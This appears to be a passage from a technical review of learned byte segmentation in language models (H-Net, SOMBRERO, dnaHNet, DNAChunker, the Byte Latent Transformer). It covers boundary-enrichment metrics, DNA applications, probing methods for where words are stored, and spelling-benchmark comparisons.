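Chinese is written without spaces between words. On Chinese text, a two-stage H-Net reached 0.703 bits per byte, compared with 0.748 for the fixed rule. The lower score favours learned boundaries, but the H-Net also had an extra stage, which may explain some of the difference.

### Counting surprisal at boundaries

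Neitemeier and colleagues replaced impressions with a measurement. Their boundary enrichment, $B$, tests whether a model cuts where the next byte is hard to predict. It is the mean surprisal of the byte that follows a boundary position, divided by the mean surprisal over all positions:

$$B = \frac{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t:\,b_t=1} s_{t+1}}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} s_{t+1}}, \qquad s_{t+1} = -\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}).$$

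Here $T$ is the number of positions, $b_t$ is 1 where a segment starts and 0 elsewhere, and $M$ is the number of segment starts. A value of 1 means that the placement of boundaries is unrelated to difficulty.

Take ten bytes from the middle of a longer text, the first ten of "a zebra ran", with invented surprisals.

| Byte read | a | space | z | e | b | r | a | space | r | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
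| Next byte | space | z | e | b | r | a | space | r | a | n |
| Surprisal of next byte, in bits | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The mean over all ten positions is 2.0 bits. If the model cuts at the two spaces, the mean after a boundary is (6.0 + 4.0) / 2 = 5.0 bits, so $B$ is 2.5.

Two boundaries could land on hard bytes by luck. To check, Neitemeier and colleagues slide the whole boundary pattern along the text, wrapping it around at the end, and recompute $B$ at each shift. This keeps the number of boundaries and the gaps between them, and changes only where they fall in the text. In the example, the nine shifted patterns give values from 0.375 to 1.625. With the original included, the ten values average exactly 1, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The $Z$-score is the number of standard deviations by which the original exceeds this average, which is (2.5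 − 1) / 0.61, or about 2.4.

With real data, the $Z$-score soon stops being informative. Neitemeier and colleagues evaluated their models on 32,768 sequences of 16,384 bytes, and every model with learned boundaries scored above 30, including a one-billion-parameter H-Net whose $B$ was only 1.19. With that much text, $B$ varies very little by chance (a standard deviation of about 0.006 would be enough to give that H-Net a $Z$-score of 30), so even a weak tendency gets a high $Z$-score. $B$ measures how strong the tendency is. In that H-Net, the byte after a boundary was on average 19 percent more surprising than a typical byte.

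A weakness of $B$ is that it uses the finished model's surprisal, measured after the main network has contributed to the prediction. If a boundary helps, it lowers the surprisal there and therefore lowers $B$. Using surprisals from one fixed outside model would avoid this and make values from different models easier to compare.

### One byte can change the reading

In the ten-byte example, moving each boundary one byte later, from the spaces to "z" and "r", lowers $B$ from 2.5 to 1.0. Neitemeier and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their H-Net, which tends to cut at the first letter of a word, whereas SOMBRERO, their own variant, tends to cut at the space before it. A cut at the first letter gives the model fresh main-network output for predicting the second letter, although the first is harder to predict. Neitemeier and colleagues find this placement counterintuitive and attribute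 H-Net's low $B$ to it.

Hwang and colleagues' one-stage model cut at the spaces. Neitemeier and colleagues trained theirs on a mix of English, German, code and mathematics, with more encoder layers and a much heavier penalty for missing the target rate. Any of these might explain why the two models cut in different places. The finding that H-Net cuts at spaces applies to particular trained models and may not hold for others.

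The offset also makes pictures of boundaries easy to misread. Most of them colour the byte that the model had just read when it started a new segment. A coloured space therefore looks attached to the next word, but it means that the main network ran just before that word's first letter.

### Better boundaries, the same loss

SOMBRERO differs from H-Net in several ways, and Neitemeier and colleagues changed them one at a time. All the one-billion-parameter models in the table use about the same computation per byte and aim for five bytes per unit. Fewer bits per byte is better.

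| Model | $B$ | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| A cut at every fifth byte | 1.001 | 0.8893 |
| H-Net | 1.19 | 0.6701 |
| H-Net with byte-level smoothing | 2.612 | 0.6571 |
| The same, without confidence weighting | 2.81 | 0.6571 |
| The same, with sigmoid scores | 2.606 | 0.6578 |
| The same, with the surprisal loss (SOMBRERO) | 3.035 | 0.6568 |
| H-Net with the surprisal loss only | 2.774 | 0.6640 |
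| H-Net, 2.19 billion parameters | 1.998 | 0.6126 |
| SOMBRERO, 2.19 billion parameters | 3.133 | 0.6128 |

Replacing H-Net's smoothing with SOMBRERO's byte-level smoothing more than doubled $B$ by itself, even though the new smoothing doesn't use surprisal. This is good evidence that next-byte prediction alone can push boundaries toward hard-to-predict bytes. SOMBRERO's final $B$ of 3.035 is weaker evidence, because its surprisal loss directly encourages such boundaries.

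From H-Net to SOMBRERO, the error falls by 0.0133 bits per byte, and smoothing accounts for 0.0130 of that. The surprisal loss, which is meant to improve the boundaries, raised $B$ from 2.606 to 3.035 but lowered the error by only 0.0010. Adding it to an otherwise unchanged H-Net lowered the error by 0.0061 (the paper's text gives 0.037, which doesn't match its table). That H-Net had a higher $B$ than the version with smoothing alone, but also a higher error. If hard-byte boundaries were the main reason for the improvement, its error should have been lower. More likely, smoothing helps mostly by giving every boundary score a training signal, and raises $B$ as a side effect.

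At 2.19 billion parameters, SOMBRERO's boundaries are much better aligned with difficulty than H-Net's, but its error is 0.0002 higher. On eight sets of test questions, H-Net averaged 47.3 percent correct and SOMBRERO 46.3 percent. Neitemeier and colleagues had not expected this. They suspect that stronger encoders and decoders leave less for the main network to correct, so exactly when it runs matters less. H-Net's $B$ also rose with size, from 1.19 to 1.998, although no loss targeted this increase.

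Boundary placement still matters. Cutting at every fifth byte raised the loss by more than 0.2 bits per byte. Sensible boundaries work much better than arbitrary ones, though the gain from aligning them very well may be close to zero.

A high $B$ also doesn't always mean that computation is well placed, because a byte can be surprising either because it takes more computation to predict or because nothing in the text determines it. Neitemeier and colleagues fed both models the string "1C2D1C3F2D1C4G3F2D", in which each digit always comes with the same letter but the order of the digits follows no pattern. Both models used main-network steps to predict the digits, where extra computation cannot help. These steps raise $B$, though they would have helped more with the letters, which can be looked up earlier in the string. A more useful score would measure how much the main network improves each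 prediction, which is close to the reward that Dauncey and Wattenhofer use to train their boundaries.

SOMBRERO discriminates more on other test strings. When "123456789" repeats, it stops cutting inside the repetitions and cuts again where a digit is missing. It also stops cutting inside the alphabet, except in a copy that lacks the letter "e". But it always places a boundary on the second character of a text, whatever that character is, so some of its boundaries follow position rather than content.

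### "Checking", whole or in pieces

Dang and colleagues propose an adaptive variant of H-Net that raises the target segment length during training. Their main evidence about its boundaries is a picture. In one sentence, an H-Net with a fixed target splits "checking" into "ch" and "ecking", joins "ecking" to "the", and spreads "model" over three segments, while the adaptive model keeps each word in one segment. They conclude that their method captures linguistic structure better.

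One sentence is not enough evidence for that conclusion. At this size, 1.3 billion parameters, the two models average 4.35 and 4.37 bytes per segment on validation text, so if the adaptive model uses fewer segments on "checking", it must use more elsewhere. "Checking" is also in the first segment of the displayed text, where a model has almost no context. And the paper gives two versions of the boundary formula, one comparing a byte with its predecessor and the other with its successor, so the position of each cut is uncertain by one byte.

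The adaptive model predicted text slightly better, at 0.760 bits per byte against 0.766, and averaged 51.7 percent on test questions against 51.1. Those gains may not come from keeping words whole. Counting how often each model splits a word, over a sample of a few thousand, would be easy and would give much better evidence than the picture.

### DNA as a stricter test

In English, it is easy to find a meaning for almost any segment after the fact. This is harder in DNA, because biologists have independently worked out what many stretches of it do. DNA is a string made up of four letters, or bases, with no spaces. Within a gene, each group of three bases, called a codon, specifies one building block of a protein. In Hwang and colleagues' early trials on the human genome, H-Net matched the perplexity of ordinary models with about 3.6 times less data, which suggests that it suits DNA.

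In *dnaHNet*, Shah, Li and colleagues (2026) trained H-Nets on 144 billion bases from bacteria and other single-celled organisms without a nucleus. They compared a two-stage model's boundaries with the annotated genome of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* in five random windows of 49,152 bases. The table gives the percentage of bases that the first stage marks as boundaries, and the percentage of those boundaries that the second stage keeps.

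| Location | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | 35.8 | 51.3 |
| Codon, first base | 6.5 | 51.8 |
| Codon, second base | 42.6 | 38.0 |
| Codon, third base | 58.4 | 55.9 |
| Coding region | 35.8 | 48.4 |
| Start codon | 35.1 | 81.3 |
| Stop codon | 34.5 | 51.7 |
| Promoter | 35.6 | 71.5 |
| Between genes | 35.3 | 74.6 |

The overall rate is about one boundary per three bases because Shah and colleagues set the first-stage target to three to match the length of a codon. But the target does not determine where in the codon a boundary falls. A model that simply cut every third base would start at an arbitrary point in each gene, so over many genes its boundaries would be spread evenly across the three codon positions. Instead, 6.5 percent of boundaries fall on the first base and 58.4 percent on the third, so the model has learned to follow the reading frame.

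Shah and colleagues go further and say the segments correspond to codons, which overstates the match. Some boundaries fall on a codon's second base and others on its third, and a codon contains 1.08 boundaries on average, so many segments must be longer or shorter than three bases. The one-byte offset suggests that, if dnaHNet marks boundaries as H-Net does, it uses its deeper stages just before the third base of a codon or the first base of the next, and almost never before the second base.

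The second stage keeps far more boundaries at start codons, at promoters (where the copying of a gene begins) and between genes than inside genes. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that it recognises functional regions. But it keeps boundaries at stop codons, which are just as functional, at only the average rate. Together, the two stages produce one unit per 5.8 bases inside genes and one per 3.8 bases between them, so the model uses more computation per base outside genes. If DNA between genes is harder to predict, a model that places more boundaries where prediction is harder would produce much the same table. Computing $B$ separately for each kind of region would help tell the two explanations apart. The figures for start codons also rest on a small sample, probably a few hundred genes, and the table has no error bars.

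dnaHNet predicts better than both a transformer and StripedHyena2 (the architecture of the genome model Evo 2). Shah and colleagues estimate that StripedHyena2 would need 3.75 times as much training computation to match dnaHNet's perplexity. They suggest that matching the codon structure contributes to this advantage, but shortening the sequence saves computation regardless of where the model places the boundaries.

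In *DNAChunker*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied the human genome with a different kind of model, one that reads in both directions and fills in masked bases. They located 29 binding motifs (short patterns that proteins attach to) and three other regulatory elements in 10,000 sequences, and counted how many segments each occurrence was spread over. The average was 1.22 segments with DNAChunker, 2.47 with a byte-pair tokenizer for DNA, and 2.32 with fixed blocks of six bases.

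Part of this gap comes from segment length, because longer segments cut short patterns less often. DNAChunker's targets amount to about nine bases per segment. A pattern of $m$ bases spans $1 + (m-1)/6$ blocks of six on average, so the 2.32 corresponds to patterns of about nine bases. Boundaries placed every nine bases without regard to motifs would split the same patterns into about 1.9 pieces. The observed 1.22 is well below that, so DNAChunker does seem to avoid cutting motifs, provided its actual segments near them are about as long as the target. A tokenizer with equally long tokens would have been a fairer baseline.

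Segment length also varies by region. Kim and colleagues recorded the longest segment in each annotated region. The median was about 14 to 16 bases in exons, the parts of genes kept in the finished RNA, and 20 to 28 in promoters and introns. In SINEs, a family of short sequences with copies scattered across the genome, it was about 32 bases for recent copies and 17 for old ones, which have had time to accumulate mutations. They interpret these differences in length as reflecting differences in information density.

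That reading has problems. A long region has more chances to contain one long segment, which may inflate the figure for introns. Simple repeats, such as the same few bases over and over, have segments as short as those in exons, although they carry little information. The training loss also gave every annotated repeat a tenth of the normal weight, using annotations from the same database that later supplied the SINE categories, so training put less pressure on the model to use units there. The reduced weight doesn't explain the difference between recent and old SINEs, since it applied to both. That difference fits an account based on predictability, because a recent copy of a common sequence is easy to fill in.

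The two DNA models show opposite patterns. dnaHNet uses longer segments inside bacterial genes than between them, while DNAChunker uses its shortest segments in human exons. The genomes are very different, so both results can be true, but they are evidence against a general rule that learned segments become shorter where the DNA matters more.

DNAChunker also provides a rare measurement of how far boundaries move when the input changes, which matters for any experiment that compares two runs. Kim and colleagues scored the similarity of the segments before and after a mutation, with 1 meaning no change. For harmless insertions and deletions, the byte-pair tokenizer scored 0.751, DNAChunker's first stage 0.851 and its second stage 0.793. When a single base was swapped for another, which leaves the length unchanged, the tokenizer scored 0.999 and the second stage 0.994. Learned boundaries therefore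 change less than a tokenizer's after an insertion or deletion, but unlike a tokenizer's, they can also move slightly in response to context.

With the same architecture and training budget, a model using learned segments scored 0.390 on a set of genome tasks, against 0.375 for one using byte-pair tokens, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With training data from many species, the gap widened to 0.448 against 0.375. Learned boundaries appear to make a better model on these tasks, though the comparison doesn't show that keeping motifs whole is the reason.

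### Can boundaries change while abilities stay?

In models converted from ordinary ones, the learned boundaries follow the parent's tokenizer, including its faults. Kim found that a byte-level conversion of Qwen3-8B kept nearly all of its parent's cuts. Kim also counted the cuts that fall inside a written character, such as between a consonant and its vowel sign, and the conversion had almost as many as its parent, within 1.54 percent. Across 17 languages, mostly from South and Southeast Asia, the parent's cuts produce 6.1 times as many units per character as in English. Removing only the cuts inside written characters would reduce that to 2.25 times.

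Whether anyone can repair such boundaries without damaging the model depends on Haltiuk's hypothesis that a byte-level model's knowledge and its boundary placement can be changed almost independently. Bolmo is convenient for testing this because each of its output symbols pairs a byte with a boundary decision. Summing the probabilities over the boundary decision gives an ordinary next-byte prediction, so a training loss can target either that prediction or the boundaries alone.

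Haltiuk plans two experiments. One would train a Bolmo model to imitate another's next-byte predictions, and check whether it learns the teacher's skill while cutting text in its own way. The other would retain the model's earlier next-byte predictions as a training target while retraining its boundary predictors. Haltiuk measures the divergence between two models' boundaries as $1 - F_1$, where $F_1$ is twice the number of shared boundaries divided by the total number in both models. If one model places five boundaries and another four, and three coincide, $F_1$ is 6/9 and the divergence is 0.33. This measure is as sensitive to the one-byte offset as $B$ is. Two models that cut at the same points but mark them a byte apart could have a divergence of 1.

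Haltiuk has so far described only preliminary measurements, without figures. They confirm that Bolmo's boundaries closely match those of its old tokenizer, which suggests that a given boundary pattern is easy to learn. Models derived from different tokenizer families diverge most clearly, so they would be the hardest test. Haltiuk also confirmed on Ukrainian models that replacing the input embeddings does not erase a model's abilities.

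The rest of the evidence is indirect. The two 2.19-billion-parameter models in the SOMBRERO comparison have different boundaries and nearly equal losses, as the hypothesis predicts, but each had its own boundaries from the start of training, and nobody changed them afterwards. The conversion of Olmo 3 into Bolmo is closer to a direct test. Ai2, which built both models, reports that the first stage froze the main network and trained only the parts around it, on 9.8 billion tokens. This shows that new local parts need little training to work with an existing main network. However, the boundaries were the ones the main network had already been trained with.

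Changing the boundaries also changes what the main network receives, because they decide which bytes go into each unit. Haltiuk expects the second experiment to be harder for this reason. It also needs a careful control, because deleting the cuts inside written characters would remove 63 percent of the units in Kim's 17 languages. If the model then got worse, the cause could be the new boundaries or just having fewer steps in which to compute.

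## Where the content of a word is stored: probing tokens, bytes and segments

A list of boundaries shows which bytes go into each unit, but not where the model stores the word those bytes spell. A model has to combine several tokens or bytes before it can treat them as "zebra", and it could do this at many positions and layers. To probe for a word, a researcher needs to know which position and layer to read the activation from.

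Two studies from 2024 show fairly well where ordinary models store the content of a word. There is much less evidence for byte-level models, and nobody seems to have probed the units of models with a main network between two local parts.

### Words gather at their last token

An ordinary transformer reads from left to right, so a word's last token is the first position where the whole word is available. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama2-7B assembles words there. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling these tokens while keeping each in a position where it normally occurs. For example, "ing" still comes last. Their probe has no trained weights. It classifies each test item as a word or nonword using the labels of the four training examples whose activations are closest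 to the item's last-token activation.

Accuracy is close to chance in the first layers, rises between layers 2 and 6, peaks at 89 percent at layer 13 and falls slightly after layer 20. To check whether the model was only picking up common token sequences and not representing finished words, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, where the sequence is just as familiar but the word is incomplete. Accuracy there reached only 61 percent. This is a good control, but 61 percent is still above chance, so familiarity probably contributes a little.

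Telling words from nonwords is easier than identifying a particular word. To test identification, Kaplan and colleagues artificially split single-token words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and applied a version of the logit lens at the last piece. They compared the activation there with the model's input vectors instead of its output matrix, because they wanted to recover the current word, not the next one. At layer 15, the closest input vector belonged to the intact word in more than 80 percent of cases.

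Words that always take several tokens have no input vector of their own. Kaplan and colleagues tested such words with a method called Patchscopes, copying the last token's activation into a new prompt and having the model repeat the word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the original tokens 64 percent of the time. For 22.6 percent of the words, no layer's activation produced the word. Probing the last token is therefore a good default, but it fails for a sizeable minority of words.

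They also tested whether the model uses what the probes find. For words split into pieces, such as "eat" and "ing", they removed the MLP outputs that matched the full word, which were found in about 5 percent of layers. Retrieval of the word fell from 85 to 18 percent, while removing equally many random MLP outputs had little effect. They then split country names in two and asked for the capitals. Accuracy fell from 88 to 41 percent when they removed the matching outputs and to 74 percent when they removed random ones, so general damage could explain only 14 of the 47 points lost.

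Kaplan and colleagues conclude that attention first collects a word's earlier pieces at its last token, and the MLPs then supply a stored vector for the complete word. The paper calls this store of vectors an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter's results on artificial splits show that this retrieval doesn't always work, since Llama 2-7B often continued the text differently after a split word than after the intact one.

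### The pieces fade as the word forms

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify a nearby token from a single activation. Each layer had separate probes for the token at that position, each of the three before it, and the next one. The training set was 428,000 tokens of mixed text. For Llama-2-7b, they tested the probes on 5,063 factual prompts that the model completes correctly and 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia.

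At the last token of a name or multi-token word, the probes' accuracy drops sharply in the early layers. From the activation at "Wars" in "Star Wars", they soon fail to recover either "Star" or "Wars". At "Star", and at most other positions, there is no such drop. Feucht and colleagues call the effect erasure and turn it into a score for any stretch of tokens. Let $\delta(t,i)$ be the fall, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that the probe at position $t$ gives to the correct token at position $t+i$. For $n$ tokens running from position $a$ to position $b$,

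$$\psi = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Bigl(\delta(b,0) + \sum_{t=a}^{b}\;\sum_{i=-2}^{-1} s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Bigr),$$

where $s(t,i)$ is 1 if the token at $t+i$ belongs to the stretch and −1 if it comes before it. Suppose that, at the end of a two-token word, the probability of the last token falls by 0.8 and that of the first by 0.7, while the falls for tokens outside the word add up to 0.2. The score is (0.8 + 0.7 − 0.2) / 5, or 0.26.

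Cutting a text into its highest-scoring stretches gives a segmentation from inside an ordinary model, but not a very good one. On 500 Wikipedia articles, 44.9 percent of the recurring stretches from Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, though the method found fewer than 2 percent of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, which has a vocabulary four times as large, only 5 percent of the stretches were words or names.

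"Erasure" is also too strong a word for a drop in a linear probe's accuracy. Both studies used Llama-2-7B. In the layers where Feucht and colleagues' probes become less accurate at identifying the tokens, Kaplan and colleagues could copy out the last activation and recover most words from it, token by token. The activation must still identify the word, and the later layers can then supply its tokens from memory. Similarly, a learned unit could identify "zebra" perfectly even if a probe for the letter "b" found nothing in it.

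### Bytes without a boundary module

A flat byte model is a transformer whose vocabulary is the 256 byte values. It has no boundary module and does not group bytes into larger units, so every layer runs on every byte. It might leave a word's content spread over the word's letters, or gather it in one place as models with tokens do.

Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024), in *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models*, compared ByT5, a flat byte model, with mT5, a close relative with an ordinary tokenizer and the same training data. They trained probes for number, tense, gender and case on 43 tasks in 17 languages, using the activation at each word's last byte or token. In the final layer, probe accuracy averaged 82.9 percent for ByT5 and 82.6 percent for mT5, compared with 77.5 percent for fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The byte model therefore encodes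 grammar about as well as the tokenized one. Its accuracy rises more after the input layer, partly because the vector at a word's last byte initially identifies only one letter, whereas mT5's last token may be the entire word.

Results varied widely around these averages. ByT5 was well ahead in Hindi (87.5 percent to 67.8) and well behind in Turkish (83.7 to 94.8). In French, both models scored far below fastText, which reached 93.0. It seems unlikely that a large model with the whole sentence available encodes less French grammar than a fixed word list. The information may be at another position in the word, or in a form these probes can't use. Each experiment also ran only once, with 200 test words per task, so gaps of a few points in a single task mean little.

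Dang, Raviv and Galke also averaged the activations over the whole word, but the last position alone gave higher accuracy. ByT5's encoder processes the sentence in both directions, so the activations at any byte of a word could have held its grammatical information. The higher accuracy at the last byte is mild evidence that byte models, too, collect information about a word at its end.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, looked for this gathering in a flat, left-to-right model with one billion parameters and 28 layers. Each prompt contained a phrase, an instruction to copy it, and the copy itself. One phrase was "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily", with the spaces removed. They measured which bytes of the original each byte of the copy attended to. In the intermediate layers, attention gathered at a few positions near the ends of words, and several consecutive bytes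 of the copy attended to the same position. The pattern remained when they separated the words with spaces, vertical bars, semicolons or "and".

This attention pattern resembles the last-token pattern in ordinary models, but the evidence is thin. The test used only ten phrases, and every word in them has five letters, so attention that landed on every fifth byte for some other reason would look the same. The maps average over all attention heads, and only a quarter of the layers use standard attention. The other layers carry information forward in a running state, which the maps don't show.

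The model's input makes the use of five-letter words more of a problem. Wang and colleagues' model adds learned vectors to each byte's vector for the sequences of five, six, seven and eight bytes that end there. At the "t" of "quiet", the five-byte sequence is the whole word, so the model receives something close to a word vector at that position before any layer has run. Much of the gathering could come from this lookup instead of from the layers. A much better test would use words of mixed lengths in a model without the lookup.

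### Seven layers on pooled bytes

Attention maps also can't show whether the gathered information is enough for later layers. Wang and colleagues tested this by running some layers of the trained model on a shorter sequence, without retraining.

1. A separate byte model with 200 million parameters computes its loss at every byte of the prompt.
2. The bytes with the highest loss start new segments, with the threshold set to give about one segment per four bytes.
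3. The large model runs normally through layer 20.
4. The activations in each segment are averaged into one vector.
5. Layers 21 to 27 run on these vectors, and the change they make to the vector of segment $j$ is its update, $\Delta_j$.
6. Every byte keeps its own activation and receives the update of the latest segment that has ended, $\hat{h}_i = h_i + \Delta_{j(i)}$.
7. The final layer runs on every byte.

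For a prompt of 400 bytes, seven of the 28 layers handle about 100 vectors. Performance stayed close to the unchanged model's on every task, including general knowledge, spelling and questions about images. Pooling did more damage in earlier layers, and performance clearly recovered only when the pooled layers began around layer 17. When Wang and colleagues applied the same pooling to a matched subword model, its performance got much worse for nearly every choice of layers. They conclude that a flat byte model develops its own local abstractions, much like those built into hierarchical models.

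The test supports the weaker claim that the late layers of this model tolerate averaging over short, predictable stretches of the prompt. The segments were based on the separate model's losses rather than on where attention concentrates, and the paper doesn't measure how often the two coincide. The averaging also doesn't have to preserve individual letters, because each byte's activation bypasses the pooled layers unchanged. Newly generated bytes aren't pooled, since each forms its own segment.

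The comparison with the subword model is uneven. Both models pool about four positions at a time, but a subword token averages 4.56 bytes on the training data, so one pooled vector covers about 18 bytes (roughly three words) in the subword model and four bytes in the byte model. Averaging three words together should do more harm than averaging four bytes. Pooling 18 bytes at a time in the byte model would show how much of the contrast comes from this difference. It would also be useful to run the model without layers 21 to 27. If it does nearly as well without them, its success with pooled vectors would be little evidence of what the vectors contain.

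### Giving a unit a label

Probing the units of hierarchical models would show directly what they contain, but no published study seems to have done this for the Byte Latent Transformer or H-Net. The same gap exists for two older models that shorten their input. One of them, *CANINE* (2021), compresses a sequence of characters before its main layers. In a question-answering evaluation across ten languages other than English, one version had an average score of 66.0 for finding the right passage, compared with 63.2 for a multilingual model with a tokenizer. These scores don't show where a word is stored.

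*MrT5* (2024) adds a gate to ByT5 that scores every byte after a fixed encoder layer, and later layers process only the bytes the gate keeps. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), diagnostic tasks show that MrT5 learns to merge relevant context into the kept bytes. Two probes could test this more directly, one predicting a deleted letter from the nearest kept byte in MrT5 and the other predicting it from the same position in plain ByT5. If the first probe did clearly better, the gate would have caused the merging.

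Before training a probe on units, a researcher has to decide which unit gets which label. Labels such as "plural" or "noun" belong to words, but learned segments don't always match words. A workable rule is to record the last byte that each unit reflects and give a word's label to the first unit that reflects the word's last byte. In H-Net, this is often the unit of the next segment, because each unit reflects the text only up to the first byte of its own segment.

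The rule can't fix every case, because one segment can cover several words. The Byte Latent Transformer, for example, puts everything in "George R.R. Martin" after the "G" into one segment. The first unit that includes all of "George" therefore also includes the surname, so a probe for first names could succeed by detecting "Martin". Researchers can record how many words each unit covers and report accuracy separately for units that cover only one word.

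The Byte Latent Transformer makes long segments where text is predictable, so keeping only the words that fill exactly one segment would select easy words and make the units look better than they are. Keeping all the words and grouping the results by how many segments each word spans avoids this bias.

Learned segments also allow an experiment that is awkward with a tokenizer. A researcher could change the Byte Latent Transformer's entropy threshold and run the same sentence through the same weights twice, with "zebra" whole in one run and split in the other. If a probe trained on both kinds of example found the word equally well in both runs, then the main network can assemble words from smaller units, as Llama2-7B does from tokens.

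### Local encoder, main network or local decoder

A hierarchical model has three places to look for a word, and the same result means something different in each. The local encoder is shallow, with a single transformer layer in most of Pagnoni and colleagues' models. In Llama2-7B, by contrast, Patchscopes can recover most multi-token words only after about five layers. One might therefore expect to find letters in the encoder and words only in the main network.

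The Byte Latent Transformer adds learned vectors for every sequence of three to eight bytes, so it can look up a short word such as "zebra" at its last letter, before the first layer. A probe that finds "zebra" in the encoder may be detecting this stored vector rather than a result the encoder computed. Training the same probe on the encoder's input vectors would help to separate the two, as would testing words longer than eight bytes.

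If a probe finds a word's tense in the main network's units, the tense reached them. Failure is harder to interpret. If the probe finds no trace of the third letter, the model may still have it, because the letter can reach the decoder by the skip path. In H-Net, some failures are certain in advance because the main network's contribution doesn't change within a segment. No probe on that contribution alone can determine whether the next letter is the "b" or the "r" of "zebra", even if the model spells the word correctly.

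H-Net's decoder adds the main network's output to the skip path's vector, so a researcher can train one probe on each term and a third on the sum. If the probe for a letter fails on the main network's output but succeeds on the skip path's vector and on the sum, then the skip path carries the letter. Removing one term at a time and measuring the change in the decoder's output would show whether the decoder uses that information.

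Probes on the local decoder have a different weakness because they sit close to the output. A probe that appears to find a stored letter may have found the model's prediction of the next letter instead, and most next letters are easy to predict. In Wang and colleagues' flat model, 56.6 percent of bytes had a loss below 0.1 bits, meaning that the model gave the correct byte a probability above 93 percent. The figures for a Byte Latent Transformer and a one-stage H-Net of similar size are 59.2 and 55.8 percent. An average over all bytes mostly measures these easy cases, so accuracy on the hard bytes should be reported separately.

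### Controls for segment length and probe size

In the Byte Latent Transformer, segment length depends on how predictable the text is, so it probably correlates with many properties researchers might probe for, such as how common a word is or whether it is a name. Length can also affect the unit's vector, because the model initializes each entry to its maximum over the segment's bytes, and adding bytes can raise that maximum but not lower it. A probe could therefore use the size of the entries as a proxy for length and predict the label from that.

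The simplest check is a second classifier that sees only the segment's length and its position in the text. Suppose it identifies names correctly 70 percent of the time and a probe on the units reaches 75. The units then add little to what length and position already provide. Researchers can also balance the data so that both classes have the same mix of lengths. A stricter control slides the whole boundary pattern along the text, as Neitemeier and colleagues did when measuring boundary enrichment, and forms new units from the shifted segments, which keep the same lengths. If the probe does equally well on the shifted units, it doesn't need the learned boundaries to read the property. However, the main network never trained on shifted segments, so this control works best on units taken straight from the encoder, before the main network processes them.

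An older problem is that a probe with enough capacity can learn a task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Dang, Raviv and Galke used small neural networks for their main results and also tried linear probes, which are less able to learn the task themselves. The usual check is Hewitt and Liang's 2019 control task, which gives every word a random label and measures how well the same probe learns those labels. If the probe scores 85 percent on real labels and 80 percent on random ones, most of its success could be memorisation.

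A control task for units should assign random labels to words rather than segments. Learned segments don't come from a fixed vocabulary, and a long one may never occur twice. A probe can't memorise a label for a segment that appears only in the test set, so random labels on segments would give a low control score and make the probe look better than it is.

Differences in probe size and training data can also make comparisons between parts of a model unfair. In the smaller one-stage H-Net, units are 1.5 times as wide as encoder vectors, so a linear probe on units has 1.5 times as many weights. A million bytes of text also yield a million encoder vectors but only about 208,000 units. Projecting both kinds of vector to the same width and training on equal numbers of examples would remove these differences.

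Feucht and colleagues handle the problem in another way. Each of their Llama-2-7b probes has about 131 million weights, a large number for 428,000 training tokens. Their main finding is still fairly safe because it rests on comparing the same probe at two kinds of position, and extra capacity doesn't explain why the probe works at "Star" and fails at "Wars". A study of hierarchical models could use the same design by training one probe on all units and comparing its accuracy on units that complete a word with its accuracy on units that stop in the middle of one.

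### Tests of spelling

Until someone runs such probes, the best evidence about how hierarchical models handle letters comes from their behaviour. The CUTE benchmark tests models on small tasks with letters and words, such as spelling a word out, swapping two letters, or adding an "l" after every "t" in "little" to get "litltlle". It shows whether a model as a whole can access and manipulate letters, but not where the model stores that information.

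| Models | Subword | Hierarchical | Flat byte | Trained on similar tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and Byte Latent Transformer, 8 billion parameters | 27.5 | 54.1 | | None reported |
| Olmo 3 and Bolmo, 7 billion | 72.9 | 78.6 | | Bolmo, a little |
| Qwen3.8 and its byte version, 27 billion | 75.2 | | 84.0 | No |
| Wang and colleagues' models, 1 billion | 76.4 | | 99.6 | Yes |
| Edman and Fraser's models, about 400 million | 39.7 | 54.9 to 71.5 | 76.6 | Yes |

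The figures are percentages, and only those within a row are comparable, because the prompts, tasks and training differ between rows. In every row, models that work on bytes do better than the subword model. Wang and colleagues' detailed results suggest that their subword model does worse because it lacks access to the letters of familiar words. It inserted letters correctly in 23.2 percent of real words but 92.2 percent of random strings, which a tokenizer usually breaks into very small pieces, so it had evidently learned how to insert a letter.

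The Byte Latent Transformer's score combines very different results on different tasks. It spelled words correctly 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent for Llama 3. But it scored only 35.9 percent at deleting letters and 7.6 percent at inserting them, almost the same as Llama 3's 34.6 and 7.5 percent. The model clearly preserves the letters of a word, but it seems to lack the ability to edit them.

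Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, trained many small models from scratch with different mixes of byte-level and word-level layers. The word-level layers run at one position per word and add their updates to the separate activation kept for each byte. Edman and Fraser then trained the models further, either on CUTE-style tasks alone or on general text with 1 percent of such tasks mixed in. The scores in the table average the results from these two kinds of training. At both sizes, the flat byte model scored higher than every hierarchical model.

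The most informative comparison is between three 12-layer models in which only the first and last layers are fully byte-level. The model with ten word-level layers in between scored 0.1 percent. Giving those ten layers byte-level attention raised the score to 44.0 percent, while giving them byte-level MLPs instead raised it only to 2.6 percent. Editing a word requires moving information from one letter to another, which attention does. In these hierarchies, the byte activations contained the letters, but only two layers could move information between letters. That would also explain why the Byte Latent Transformer, which has only a few byte-level layers, can spell words but not edit them.

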